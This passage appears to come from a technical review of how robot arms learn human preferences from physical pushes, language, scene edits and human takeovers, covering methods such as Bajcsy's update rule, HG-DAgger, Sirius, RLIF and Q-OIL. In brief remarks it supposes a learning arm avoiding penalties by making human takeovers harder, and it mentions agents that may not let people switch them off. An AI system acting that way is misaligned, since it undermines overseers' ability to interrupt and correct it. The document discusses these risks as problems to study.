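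The fast method's regret is about 13% higher, which seems acceptable for an answer in real time. However, the fuller solution also assumes that the objective will be known at the next step. The comparison therefore measures only what the arm loses by keeping a single estimate and working with whole paths, not what it could gain by testing the person's preferences. The test problem is also very small, with one unknown weight.

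The main evidence from human participants is a study that Bajcsy and colleagues ran with ten members of the University of California, Berkeley community, aged 18 to 34. Each participant worked with a seven-jointed robot arm that learned from pushes in one condition and used impedance control alone in the other. The order of the conditions varied between participants.

After a practice task, each person did three tasks twice in each condition. In one task the arm tilted the cup, in another it carried the cup too high, and in the third it passed over a laptop. The planned trip took 15 seconds. The experimenters chose the objective for each task, showed participants the arm's original and desired paths, and asked them to get the desired behaviour with as little physical intervention as possible.

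When the arm learned, participants used less force and spent less time pushing, and the arm's path was closer to the desired one. All three differences were statistically significant (p < 0.0001). Participants also rated the arm on scales from 1 to 7, where higher is better:

| Rating | Impedance control | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| The arm understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Correcting it took little effort | 1.25 | 5.10 |
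| It worked with me | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| I could anticipate its response | 4.90 | 4.70 |

The last difference could easily be due to chance. One participant said that after a hard enough push, the arm seemed to "fall into another mode". That is a fair description of how it feels when an arm changes its weights and replans, if the person can't see either step. This could be a real problem for someone who has to decide whether to push again or reach for the switch.

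The large differences in the other ratings are partly due to what the learning robot was compared with. An arm under impedance control cannot learn, so it was almost guaranteed a low score for understanding. The study had no path-bending condition, so the evidence that updating the weights works better than bending the path comes from the simulation.

The sample was also small, and everyone in it had a technical background, so they may have found it easier than most people to work out what a push would do. A more serious limitation is that the experimenters assigned the participants' objective. This gave the researchers a known answer to measure against, but each task had only one feature to correct, and that feature was already on the arm's list. The study shows that people can steer such an arm to a known objective with little effort. It did not test the harder question of whether the arm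 can discover what someone privately wants.

### What recent work does differently

The original results are five to nine years old, and later researchers have relaxed most of the assumptions behind them and worked with more data. Wang and colleagues use 3,585 corrections from 120 people, who each spent an hour supervising an arm as it placed shapes into matching holes. The participants were told that the arm was learning from them, but it followed preset paths, so the data covers how people push and not how well an arm learns.

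Many of these people waited until nearly the end of the trip to step in. This is a practical problem for any method that learns during the task, because a late push leaves little of the trip to improve. Late pushes may be less common when the robot is carrying coffee, because a cup that is too high is too high from the start, whereas an arm heading for the wrong hole only becomes obviously wrong near the end.

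The update rule treats every push as separate evidence about θ. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can go wrong. Two robot arms carry a bag of groceries, and a person can push only one arm at a time. The person pushes one arm away from an obstacle, which squeezes the bag, and then corrects the other arm. A method that interprets the first push on its own wrongly learns that the person wants to squeeze the bag.

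Li and colleagues instead score the whole series of pushes so far. For each candidate θ, their software measures how well the intermediate paths do, giving more weight to recent ones, and subtracts the person's total effort. It then compares this score with that of the best series of corrections someone with that θ could have made. Finding the best series is slow, so the software does it in advance for a sample of possible θ values. In an online study and one with a real robot, this method learned people's objectives better than treating each push separately or using only the final path.

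Wang and Fitzgerald replace the weighted sum with a small neural network that scores the robot's behaviour. They train it using 876 corrections from the same 120 people and test whether it can infer which location the person had in mind. They measure error as the mismatch between the inferred and true distributions over locations, where 0 is perfect. When they compared the corrected path with the planned one point by point, the error was 1.57 with a weighted sum and 0.07 with the network. When they compared only the averages of the two paths, which is closer to what the 2017 rule does, the error was 1.70 with a weighted sum and 0.70 with the network.

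Based on these numbers, both the weighted sum and the whole-path totals seem to lose useful information. But the numbers come from a task about reaching the right place, and a simple sum may work much better for a preference such as keeping a cup low. Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet used the learned scores to control a robot.

*QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) keeps the 2017 update but also uses what the person says while pushing. A language model identifies which features the remark is about and estimates how much their weights should change and how certain that estimate is. The software then lets those weights move freely and holds the others almost fixed. If someone said "keep it lower" during the push in the worked example, the weight on closeness would rise as before, but the weight on uprightness would stay close to 0.

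In simulated driving and manipulation tasks, the error in the learned objective was more than 70% lower than with pushes alone. Participants in two user studies also found the system easier to understand, which is encouraging because predictability showed no clear improvement in 2017.

Language can also help when the feature is missing from the list. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a system that uses spoken or written corrections to add missing features, broaden ones that are too specific and hide irrelevant ones. The robot then uses the edited list to learn its objective from demonstrations. A person could use this to add the laptop to the coffee arm's list.

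Song, Liang and Zheng (2026), in *TATIC*, treat brief pushes as commands instead. They argue that learning from pushes often requires a person to keep guiding the arm, which is tiring over a long task. Their system estimates the force of a push from the torques at the robot's joints, and a trained network classifies it as one of five commands: guide, yield, slow, stop or switch target. The network also estimates details such as direction or speed. It scored 0.904 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy that counts the five commands equally, and the system worked on a real robot that was helping to take apart a desktop computer.

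Unlike the 2017 method, this approach can handle a request to slow down. But it changes the current motion without updating any weights, so it doesn't learn a lasting preference.

### Correcting the surroundings instead of the robot

All of these methods learn from a movement of the robot, and some preferences are hard to express that way. When a person drags a robot's arm away from a laptop, they also move it away from the edge of the table, lengthen its path and change its posture. If a cup stands next to the laptop, they move the arm away from that too. Any of these changes could be the reason for the drag.

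Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, propose keeping the robot's motion fixed and having the person change the scene. The system replays the motion while the person moves objects until the motion becomes acceptable. If moving a laptop fixes the problem, the laptop must have been the cause, because the robot's path hasn't changed. People make these edits in extended reality, where a virtual robot can't break anything. They can also change an object's properties, such as by swapping a full cup for an empty one.

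The software learns a new feature from a series of such edits, assuming that each step makes the problem smaller. One version scores every object separately, using its type, its properties and its position relative to the robot's gripper. Moving the laptop to the left changes that relative position in the same way as moving the gripper to the right, so this version can learn from both robot corrections and scene edits. Two other versions use a neural network that also represents how objects relate to each other.

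Ngui and colleagues tested all three versions, along with an earlier method that learns features from robot movements. With only a laptop to avoid, every method learned the feature from robot corrections. When they put a cup beside the laptop, none of the methods could identify the laptop as the relevant object from robot corrections. With scene edits, the version that scores objects separately came close to learning the correct feature. The two network versions marked out too wide an area, and the earlier method failed to connect the feature to the laptop.

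In a third test, the preference was for the robot to avoid the laptop when carrying an open cup but not a closed one. The researchers used only robot corrections, with additional examples showing that the closed cup didn't matter. The network versions made almost no error with the closed cup. The earlier method has no information about whether a cup is open, so it learned to avoid the laptop in both cases.

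These results are preliminary. Ngui and colleagues created the corrections themselves, and they have yet to study how people choose between moving the robot and moving the scene. The method learns what a feature is, but not its importance relative to other concerns, such as a longer route. They hope to learn how much it matters from edits that stop exactly where the motion becomes acceptable. Because the person edits a replay, the correction can improve the next trip but can't change one already under way, such as when the robot is carrying a cup toward the keyboard.

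## Separating what the person meant from what they moved

When the person in the last section pressed the coffee cup toward the table, they also tipped it slightly. The rule that updates every weight at once gave the arm weights of (0.2, −0.05), so the arm slightly favoured a tilted cup. Slips like this are common because it is hard to push an arm with seven joints in exactly one way.

A push can also mislead the software when the person is correcting something that isn't on the list of features, or making the first of two pushes that only make sense together. People also decide when to step in based on things besides the fault itself, such as how well the robot has done so far.

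### Accidental changes

Losey and colleagues deal with slips by assuming that the person wants to change only one feature at any moment. The software compares the intended path with the planned one and keeps only the feature that changed most. In the coffee example, closeness to the table rose by 0.4 and uprightness fell by 0.1, so the software updates only the weight on closeness, and the new weights are (0.2, 0). It chooses a feature again at every time step, so a person can correct the height first and the tilt a moment later.

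This rule is a shortcut for a longer calculation. If someone wants to change only the weight on feature i and pushes perfectly, the features should change in the direction J_i, the direction they would take if the arm replanned with a slightly different weight on i. Losey and colleagues assume that, when the person means to correct feature i, the probability of the observed change ΔΦ is proportional to exp(|J_i · ΔΦ|). The software should therefore pick the feature that makes this largest. Working out J_i takes too long during a push, so they assume that changing a weight mostly changes its own feature. The most likely feature is then the one that changed most.

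The shortcut works only if the features have comparable scales, so Losey and colleagues normalise them. If the software measured tilt in degrees and closeness from 0 to 1, the shortcut would pick tilt almost every time. The rule can also keep the slip and discard the correction. If the person lowers the cup by only 0.1 and accidentally tips it by 0.2, the new weights are (0, −0.1), and the arm learns nothing about height. Updating every weight would at least have raised the weight on closeness to 0.05.

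Losey and colleagues first compared the two rules in a simulation. A point-like robot carried coffee across a plane, and the simulated person wanted it closer to the table but didn't care how close it came to their body. When the person pushed perfectly, both rules gave the same result. When the pushes were noisy and tended to pull the robot toward the person, the person corrected the robot at an average of 5.24 time steps with the all-features rule and 3.56 with the one-feature rule. With the all-features rule, the person accidentally taught the robot to come closer to them early in the trip and spent the rest of it undoing the mistake.

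They then ran a study with twelve people from the University of California, Berkeley, eleven of whom had technical backgrounds. A seven-jointed arm carried a cup to a table, and the features were the length of the route, the distance from the table and the cup's orientation. In one task only the distance from the table was wrong, and in the other the cup's orientation was wrong too. Every participant did both tasks with both rules. The researchers explained how the rules differed but did not tell anyone how to push the arm.

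| Result with the one-feature rule, compared with the all-features rule | Only height wrong | Height and tilt wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between learned and true weights | No clear difference | Better |
| Height on the final learned path | Worse | Better |
| Tilt on the final learned path | Better | Better |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer | Fewer |

The results were more mixed when only one feature needed changing, even though this case fits the rule's assumption of a single intended change. The rule protected the tilt, which was already right, but participants ended up with a less accurate height, possibly because the rule discarded the part of the push that was about height whenever the tilt changed more than the height.

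Participants also pushed with similar force and for similar amounts of time under the two rules, and the paths the arm actually followed did not differ in quality overall. The advantage was mainly in the arm's final weights, which matters most if it keeps them for the next trip. Participants still rated the one-feature rule as better at learning what they meant and less likely to make them undo earlier corrections, but they didn't feel more successful at teaching the task.

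### A missing feature

Suppose the arm's list of features includes height but not tilt, and someone twists the cup upright. The twist happens to lower the cup a little. Both update rules attribute the correction to height, because it is the only listed feature that changed.

Keeping a probability for every candidate objective would not solve this. The software would work out which objective best explains the push, but not whether any of them explains it well. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) addresses the second question by estimating the rationality coefficient β from each push instead of fixing it in advance. If a push looks almost random under every known objective, β is low. This may mean that the person is clumsy or that they are pursuing something the software can't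 represent.

To estimate β, the software first works out how the push changed the known features. It then looks for the weakest push that would have changed them by the same amount. If the person used much more force than that, most of their effort had no effect on anything the software knows about. The estimate is

β = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

where u is the person's push, u* is the weakest equivalent push, k is the number of directions in which the person can push, and λ is the weight on effort.

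For example, suppose height is the only known feature and two people push equally hard. One pushes with 10 newtons down and 2 newtons sideways, and the other with 2 newtons down and 10 sideways. The squared force is 104 in both cases. The first person could have lowered the cup by the same amount with 10 newtons straight down, so the difference in the formula is 104 − 100 = 4. The second could have done it with 2 newtons, so the difference is 104 − 4 = 100. The estimated β is therefore 25 times higher for the first person.

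To interpret these values, the software needs examples. Bobu and colleagues collected pushes from people whom they had told what to correct, so they knew which pushes the arm's features could explain. From these they learned which values of β are typical of explained and unexplained pushes. For a new push, the software uses β and the size of the feature change to calculate w, the probability that the known features explain it. The update then becomes

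θ_new = θ_old + αw(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))

This is the original rule when w is 1, and it leaves the weights unchanged when w is 0. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a 0.4 change in closeness, the weight on closeness rises by 0.18 if w is 0.9 and by 0.02 if w is 0.1. Bobu and colleagues estimate β separately for each feature because people often change several features by accident, so the method also partly protects against slips.

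One example is an arm that has a feature for distance from the table but none for the angle of the cup. When a person repeatedly turned the cup upright, the original rule kept changing the weight on distance from the table, and the arm's path began to oscillate. With the estimated β, that weight changed much less and the path stayed smooth, but the arm still did not learn to keep the cup upright.

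The estimate of fit misses some misunderstandings. If someone presses the cup straight down to get it under a hanging lamp, and the lamp isn't on the list of features, the push is also a perfectly efficient way to bring the cup closer to the table, so the software will treat it as explained. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and expect it to get worse as the list grows, because a longer list can explain almost any single push. Only a variety of pushes would show that no single objective explains them all. Conversely, a clumsy push about a known feature can look unexplained, and if the arm then learns little from it, the person has to push again.

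A missing feature can also affect whether an agent lets people switch it off, as "When uncertainty is not enough to make the agent defer" discusses.

### Asking about a feature

Bobu and colleagues suggest that when no feature on the robot's list explains a push, the robot could either discard the push or stop and ask for clarification. Discarding it is safe only if the arm still physically yields to the person. Asking is more useful, because the answer can supply the missing feature. As the last section described, the person can name that feature in words or move objects around until the robot's path becomes acceptable.

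Sometimes the feature is on the robot's list, but people haven't shown how much it matters. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) give an example in *Robots That Know What to Ask*. A person guides a robot arm carrying coffee through several trips, concentrating on keeping the cup upright, and the arm passes a laptop at a different distance each time. The software can't tell whether the person doesn't care how close the arm gets to the laptop or was too busy with the cup to show that they do.

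The method measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations, because features that people attend to tend to vary little. It compares this variation with what simulated people produce when they care about the feature and when they ignore it. A language model first removes features that probably don't matter, such as the distance to an apple. The robot then names the feature that people seem to have neglected, with a sentence such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations.

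The software also weighs the evidence differently, relying mainly on the new demonstrations for the feature it asked about and on the original ones for everything else.

Merker and colleagues tested the explanations with twelve people and a real robot arm. Each person gave demonstrations under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot carry out what it had learned so far, and after an explanation that named the neglected feature. On a scale from 0 to 1, the explanations improved the robot's performance by 0.021 on average. Performance fell by 0.018 when people had no guidance and by 0.016 when they had watched the robot.

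Most of this gain seems to come from the weighting. When the researchers weighted all demonstrations equally, performance in the explanation condition fell by 0.017. When they used the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer statistically significant. But the weighting makes sense only if the software has reason to assume that the person attended to a particular feature, and the explanation provides that reason. In the explanation condition, participants overwhelmingly reported emphasising the feature the robot named. After watching the robot, participants often misidentified the problem.

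The explanations did not reduce people's workload, and only five of the twelve preferred them. Five others preferred watching the robot, and some of them found it easier to fix a path they could see. The experimenters made sure the explanation always named the right feature, so the study doesn't show how people respond when it names the wrong one.

All of this evidence comes from full demonstrations. After an ambiguous push, a coffee arm could ask a similar question, such as whether the person meant to change the height or the tilt, but a single push doesn't let it analyse variation between attempts. It would need another way to decide when to ask, perhaps based on a low β or on two features that changed by similar amounts.

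### Pushes that belong together

The bag of groceries in the last section showed how the first push in a series can look like a request for something the person doesn't want. The same can happen with one arm. Suppose someone pulls the coffee cup away from the laptop, which also lifts it, and then presses it back down:

| Path | Clearance from the laptop | Closeness to the table |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | 0.2 | 0.4 |
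| After the sideways pull | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| After the press down | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The software considers two objectives, A and B. Both give clearance a weight of 2, but A gives closeness a weight of 1 and B gives it −1, so under B the person wants the cup high. The sideways pull raises the score by 0.9 under A and by 1.5 under B. If the software treats this pull as a separate event, it will multiply the odds of B over A by about 1.8. The arm may then lift the cup higher before the person can press it down.

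Li and colleagues avoid this by scoring the series as a whole, as the last section described. The score is

D = Σ α^(K−t) R(ξ_t; θ) − γ Σ ‖a_t‖²

Here K is the number of pushes so far, ξ_t is the path after push t, and R is that path's score under a candidate θ. α is the discount on earlier paths, not the learning rate, and γ weights the effort of each push a_t. The software compares D with the best value K pushes could have reached under the same θ.

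In the coffee example, suppose the sideways pull is the best single correction under both A and B. The pull then gives the software no reason to prefer either, and the cup stays where it is. Once the person presses down, the evidence favours A. With a discount of 0.5 and ignoring effort, the two paths score 3.05 under A, the best available score. They score 1.75 under B, but leaving the cup alone after the first pull would have scored 2.25. This makes A at least 1.6 times as likely relative to B, and including the effort of an unnecessary push would increase the difference.

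The agent could instead wait until after the last push and learn only from the final path. Li and colleagues object that this helps only on the next trip. The final path may also be misleading, because someone who can correct only one thing at a time may leave a path that is right about the laptop in one stretch and the height in another.

Their method relies on results calculated in advance for the arm's starting path, so a new kitchen layout would require new calculations. It also treats every push so far as part of one series, although a person might correct the height at the start of a trip and something unrelated at the end.

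### What the moment of a push adds

The software can also learn something about what a person wants from when they push. Suppose the arm is carrying a cup toward the right end of the table, and the person pushes it just as it turns away from the left end. They probably wanted the cup on the left, since someone who wanted it in the middle would have had no reason to push yet.

Wang and colleagues tested this idea on the last section's shape-placing data from 120 people. They trained a neural network to predict when someone would intervene, given the robot's path and the correct hole. They then used Bayes' rule to infer which hole the person had in mind from the time of the correction. They combined this timing evidence with where the person first gripped the robot and which way they first moved it.

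For corrections that began in the first 90% of the path, combining timing and position identified the goal better than either did alone. With later corrections included, the combination did worse than position alone. Timing also added nothing when the software had the position where the person let go, because people usually let go very close to the right hole. Timing therefore seems most useful in the first moments of a push, when the arm has to respond before the correction is complete.

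Their results also cast some doubt on the usual choice model. A network that used seven measures of the robot's motion predicted interventions better than one that used only the efficiency of its path. For example, it mattered whether the robot was moving in the expected direction, so people seem to respond to more than how far a path falls short of the best one.

The robot's track record matters too. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, assigned 60 people to supervise either a competent or an incompetent robot. Each person watched the robot, which again only appeared to learn, make 64 attempts to place a shape in a hole of the matching colour. The competent robot's planned path would have succeeded 75% of the time, and the incompetent robot's 25%.

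They also varied how easy the motion was to read. *Legible* motion exaggerates the early part of a path so an observer can quickly tell where the robot is going. *Predictable* motion takes the efficient path that an observer who already knew the goal would expect. A third version misled the observer by first moving toward the wrong holes.

The researchers expected people to trust the competent robot and give it more leeway, but found the opposite:

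| | Competent robot | Incompetent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Path remaining at the first correction, legible motion | 16% | 4% |
| Path remaining at the first correction, predictable motion | 14% | 5% |
| Planned failures that people did not correct | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Planned successes that people corrected anyway | 9.8% | 2.0% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a good robot to a higher standard and step in at the first sign of trouble, but give a poor one the benefit of the doubt until it is clearly about to fail. Legible motion had no clear effect on how accurately people judged whether a correction was necessary. With only ten people in each combination of conditions, the study could have missed a moderate effect. The timing analysis also treated each person's corrections as independent, which probably makes its results look more certain than they are.

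An early push may therefore reflect the person's expectations more than the size of the fault, so software that interprets timing should account for the robot's recent success rate. A trip without a push is also weaker evidence of approval when the robot is incompetent. At these rates, people would leave about five of the incompetent robot's 48 planned failures uncorrected, but fewer than one of the competent robot's 16. Wang and colleagues advise trusting a lack of correction less when the robot is competent, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers.

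The same study tested the assumption that people trade precision against effort. People who pushed harder tended to place the shape more accurately, but the correlation was weak, and weakest for an incompetent robot with legible motion. A hard push is therefore only slight evidence that the person was careful, although the update rule changes the weights more when a harder push bends the path more.

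### Learning from before and after the push

Wang and Fitzgerald turn the timing and content of a correction into comparisons, which they use to train the scoring network from the last section. For the part after the person steps in, they divide the corrected and planned paths into 30 points and assume that the person prefers each corrected point to the matching planned one. For the part before, they assume either a steady decline or a peak followed by a decline, the two hypotheses from "What a switch-off tells the agent."

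Besides inferring the location the person had in mind, they used the learned scores to forecast how many seconds remained before the person would intervene. These were the average errors in the runs they used to choose the model's settings:

| Comparisons used for training | Error in inferring the goal (0 is perfect) | Error in forecasting the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected path over planned path, point by point | 0.07 | 1.18 s |
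| Steady decline before the intervention | 0.16 | 0.94 s |
| Peak, then decline | 0.24 | 1.11 s |

The corrected path was more useful for inferring what people wanted, but the earlier motion better predicted when they would act. A version that used both did about as well on each task as the better source alone. It also worked for people whose corrections were not in the training data. Shuffling the order of the scores made the forecasts worse, so the network was using how the robot's behaviour changed over time.

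On both tasks, a steady decline did better than a peak followed by a decline. This suggests that people grow more dissatisfied as they watch, at least when a robot is heading for the wrong place. A robot arm carrying coffee might be different, because a cup above a laptop can suddenly become a problem.

The analysis also covers only corrections from the first 90% of the path, since too little motion remained after later ones to compare. This left about a quarter of the corrections people made.

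### Handling one push

A builder could combine these methods into a series of checks for each push. The research groups tested their methods separately, so the combination would need its own tests. The arm should yield to the push in every case, because the checks only determine what it learns.

1. Was the push deliberate? A brief knock on the arm's elbow probably wasn't, while a hand that grips the cup and keeps pressing probably was. The estimate of β catches some accidents, because a random knock usually wastes most of its force. It can't catch one that happens to push the cup straight down.

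2. Which features changed? The software bends the planned path and compares the totals. If one change is much larger than the others, as with 0.4 for closeness and −0.1 for uprightness, it can keep that one alone. If two are similar in size, the arm should ask which one the person meant or wait for another push.

3. Can the known features explain it? If β is low for every feature, the software should leave the weights almost unchanged and the arm should ask what is wrong. A builder should also keep a record of these pushes, because several unexplained ones near the same object suggest that a feature is missing.

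4. Does it belong to a series? A second push that reverses a side effect of the first is a good sign that it does. The software should then go back to the weights it had before the first push and score the two together.

5. How far should the weights move? The step is αw times the change in the chosen feature. In the coffee example, with α = 0.5 and w = 0.9, the weights go from (0, 0) to (0.18, 0). A smaller α is sensible if the robot usually does well, since people corrected about one in ten of the competent robot's good attempts.

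## Learning from a person who takes over control

A person who takes over control provides a sequence of actions that the software can copy without inferring the reasons for them. After a push, the software has to infer a whole path from one force. Takeovers also tend to happen in the situations the robot handles worst, where examples are most useful.

### Why good demonstrations are not enough

Suppose someone teaches the coffee arm by guiding it through fifty good trips, and the arm learns to copy them. None of the trips goes near the laptop, so the data contains no example of how to move away from it. If the arm makes a small mistake and drifts toward the laptop, it ends up somewhere it has never been, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

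Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) showed in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a policy that errs with probability ε in the situations the demonstrations cover can make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps, because one early mistake can cause mistakes at every later step. On a trip of 100 steps with an ε of 0.001, a policy that recovers immediately from each mistake makes 0.1 mistakes on average. A policy that never recovers makes about 5, and on a trip twice as long it makes about 19.

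Their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects data wherever the policy goes:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run that policy and record the situations it reaches.
3. Have the expert give the right action for each of them.
4. Add these labels to the data, train a new policy on everything, and go back to step 2.

With enough rounds, one of the resulting policies has an expected cost of at most

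J(expert) + uTε_N + a constant

Here J(expert) is the expert's cost and ε_N is the lowest error that any single policy could have achieved on the situations collected. The number u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert acts from then on. When a person can steer the cup back within a few steps, u is small and the cost grows with T instead of T². But nobody can undo a coffee spill on the keyboard, so in the worst case u grows with the length of the trip and the guarantee is no better than for plain copying.

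### Letting the person decide when to step in

DAgger suits an expert that is a computer program, such as the planner that Ross and colleagues used to label a Super Mario game, but it is awkward for human experts. In its simplest form, the policy keeps control while the person supplies actions that have no effect. In another version, control switches at random between the person and the policy at every step.

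Kelly and colleagues argued in 2018 that both versions produce bad labels, because people need to feel what their actions do and tend to overcorrect when the response seems delayed. HG-DAgger, the takeover scheme from the first section, avoids this by giving the person uninterrupted control until they hand it back.

The HG-DAgger paper compared the methods on a two-lane road with parked cars to steer around. Each method started from a policy trained on 10,000 recorded actions, then added about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, the HG-DAgger policy left the road and hit cars less often than the others. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when its policy was driving more of the time. HG-DAgger collected fewer labels than planned in the last round because its policy no longer got into much trouble.

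HG-DAgger also uses the timing of takeovers to learn when its policy is unreliable. The policy is a group of neural networks, and the system records how much their outputs differ whenever the person takes over. The average over the last quarter of these records becomes a warning threshold. The method depends on a person noticing danger and reacting quickly, so Kelly and colleagues advise against using it where people can't.

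### Using the moments around a takeover

HG-DAgger discards everything the robot did by itself. Sirius, which Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Robot Learning on the Job*, keeps it and sorts each recorded step into one of four classes: demonstrations, the robot's own actions, takeovers, and the moments just before a takeover. It then trains the policy to copy all of these actions with a different weight for each class:

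maximise the average of w(s, a) × log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in situation s. Takeovers get a high weight because they are scarce and come from difficult situations. The moments before them get a low weight because the person evidently thought the robot was about to fail.

Suppose a coffee trip has 100 recorded steps: 75 ordinary ones, 5 just before a takeover and 20 during it. If every step has equal weight, the takeover makes up 20% of the total training weight, and the arm also learns to repeat the five steps that brought the cup toward the laptop. If ordinary steps have a weight of 1, the five before the takeover 0 and those during it 3, the takeover's share rises to 44% and the arm learns nothing from those five steps.

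Sirius raised success rates over the best earlier methods by 8% on two simulated tasks and 27% on two tasks with real robots. It worked about as well with 15% of the stored data as with all of it. People also had to step in less often as it learned. *ARMADA* (2025) reports that the intervention rate fell by 8.8 percentage points over three rounds for Sirius and by 23.3 for its own system. Such counts can mislead, for reasons given in "Testing that a trained agent can be stopped".

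### When the person leaves the robot alone

Sirius copies the robot's ordinary actions on the assumption that they were reasonable. Spencer and colleagues (2022) interpret a lack of intervention more carefully. *Q-OIL* summarises their method as using interventions to constrain the robot's value function, its estimate of future reward. The designer sets a threshold for "good enough", and training pushes the estimate above it for steps the person let pass and below it for steps that led to a takeover. Training therefore only requires an uninterrupted action to be acceptable, so the robot can still find a better one.

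*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* applies a similar idea to a fixed policy with a learned correction added to its actions. During a takeover, the training target is the difference between the person's action and the one the policy proposed. At all other times, the target is the correction the robot just applied, with a lower weight. A penalty also pulls every correction toward zero, because the correction could otherwise drift in situations where nobody has ever taken over.

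The researchers tested this on the task of inserting three types of plug into a power strip, with two hours of human work per learning method and ten trials per plug. The success rate rose from 10.0% to 53.3%, compared with 20.0% for HG-DAgger. They did not test the treatment of silence separately, so it may have contributed little to this gain. Any such method also needs evidence that the person was watching, for the reasons in "What a switch-off tells the agent".

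### Learning from reward

With every method that copies people, the robot also learns their mistakes. People can often see that something is going wrong more easily than they can fix it. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment, when it should learn not to get into that position.

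Their method learns from the fact that the person stepped in, whether or not the person's actions were good. The step just before a takeover gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0. The system stores all steps, including the person's, and uses reinforcement learning to train the policy to incur as little penalty as possible. With a 5% discount per step, an action that leads to a takeover 20 steps later has a value of about −0.36. A robot arm serving coffee could therefore learn to choose a different route as it leaves the cabinet, long before the person had grabbed it.

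In simulation, the method did two to three times as well on average as the best variant of DAgger, with a larger advantage when the simulated person was less skilled. The method relies on people stepping in more often when the robot acts badly, and most of the simulated people were designed to do so. An arm could also avoid the penalty by making takeovers harder, a problem covered in "Keeping interruptions from distorting what is learned".

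HIL-SERL, a system from 2025, uses a reward for completing the task instead. As *UniIntervene++* describes it, the person's actions go into two stores, one for demonstrations and one for everything the robot experiences, and each round of training draws on both. The person's actions therefore appear often in training, but the robot learns how good they were from the reward, so it can come to outperform the person. This takes a lot of practice. In the plug experiment, HIL-SERL succeeded in only 3.3% of trials after two hours of human data.

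| Method | What it stores | What training aims for | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | Situations the policy reached, with the expert's action for each | Match the expert | The expert can label any situation, as a planner can |
| HG-DAgger | The person's actions during takeovers | Match the person | The person is skilled and reacts in time |
| Sirius | Every step, sorted by class | Match the actions, weighted by class | Someone supervises the robot throughout a long deployment |
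| Silence as approval | Every step, with a record of when the person stepped in | Keep uninterrupted behaviour above a threshold | The person watches closely and steps in reliably |
| RLIF | Every step, with −1 just before a takeover | Avoid takeovers | The person spots mistakes but corrects them poorly |
| HIL-SERL | Every step with its task reward, and takeovers twice | Complete the task | The robot can measure success and has time to practise |

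### What people do when they take over

The choice among these methods depends partly on the people who take over. *Q-OIL* (November 2026) has the most detailed evidence about them, from a study of eight people who had all controlled robots remotely before. They watched a simulated robot through two camera views as it learned with HIL-SERL, and took over with a handheld controller. The study produced 24 runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. To judge the actions, the researchers trained a strong policy for each task and used its estimates of how quickly any action would lead to success.

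At the moment of a takeover, the robot's action was hardly worse by this measure than at other times. The difference was in the steps leading up to it, during which progress had stalled or reversed. The researchers compared how well three rules predicted takeovers:

| Rule for predicting a takeover | Predictions that were right | Takeovers it caught |
|---|---|---|
| Progress has stalled | 17.5% | 60.6% |
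| The current action is poor | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Random, at the rate people stepped in | 8.4% | 8.4% |

Stalled progress was the best of the three predictors, but more than 80% of its predictions were wrong. People evidently also take over for other reasons, or at somewhat arbitrary moments.

Their corrections were also far from expert. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. After a typical takeover action, the robot needed about three times as many steps to finish as after the best available action, compared with about twice as many for actions in ordinary demonstrations. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from success than it was when the person stepped in.

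These numbers probably understate somewhat how well people did. If the reference policy grasps an object from the left, a good grasp from the right may count as a mistake. The controls were also simplified, and people might do better with a robot they can touch. Even so, a method that treats every takeover as correct rests on a doubtful assumption.

The study also casts doubt on earlier comparisons of learning methods, because many of them used simulated people. HG-DAgger did relatively well when the simulated people reacted to poor actions, and HIL-SERL did better when they stepped in at random. When the simulated people reacted to stalled progress, the ranking of six methods matched the ranking from a separate test with four real people.

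### Learning from clumsy takeovers

The *Q-OIL* researchers use takeovers as hints about what to try. Their method adds a small bonus to the reward for each step under human control, so the robot explores similar actions and keeps the ones that turn out to work. It estimates future reward in two ways. One estimate counts only the task reward. The other, which guides the policy, has the target

task reward + bonus + γ × (the first estimate, at the next step)

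where γ is the discount on later reward. The bonus therefore counts only for the takeover steps themselves. If the robot used a single estimate, the bonus would spread backward to the steps before the takeover, and the robot would come to value the mistakes that brought the person in.

As takeovers become rarer, the agent receives fewer bonuses and learns mainly from the task reward. On a real two-armed robot that had to pour coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker, the method succeeded in 7 of 10 trials. The best competing method, which combined reinforcement learning with copying, succeeded in 3. People were in control for 10.7% of training with the bonus and 23.8% without it.

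Takeovers are harder still on a humanoid robot, where the operator has to match the robot's whole body and both hands. In *ROVE* (2026), a team led by XPENG Robotics found that even skilled operators hesitate or pull a hand back before making progress. The team therefore split each recording into three stages: the robot acting alone, the operator adapting to its position, and the operator recovering the task.

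Each step incurs a penalty of 1, so faster completion scores higher, and the end of the adaptation stage incurs a penalty of 500. The larger penalty lowers the value of everything before it, including the operator's fumbling, but doesn't affect the value of the recovery that follows. Placing it at the start of the takeover would have scored the fumbling as part of a good recovery.

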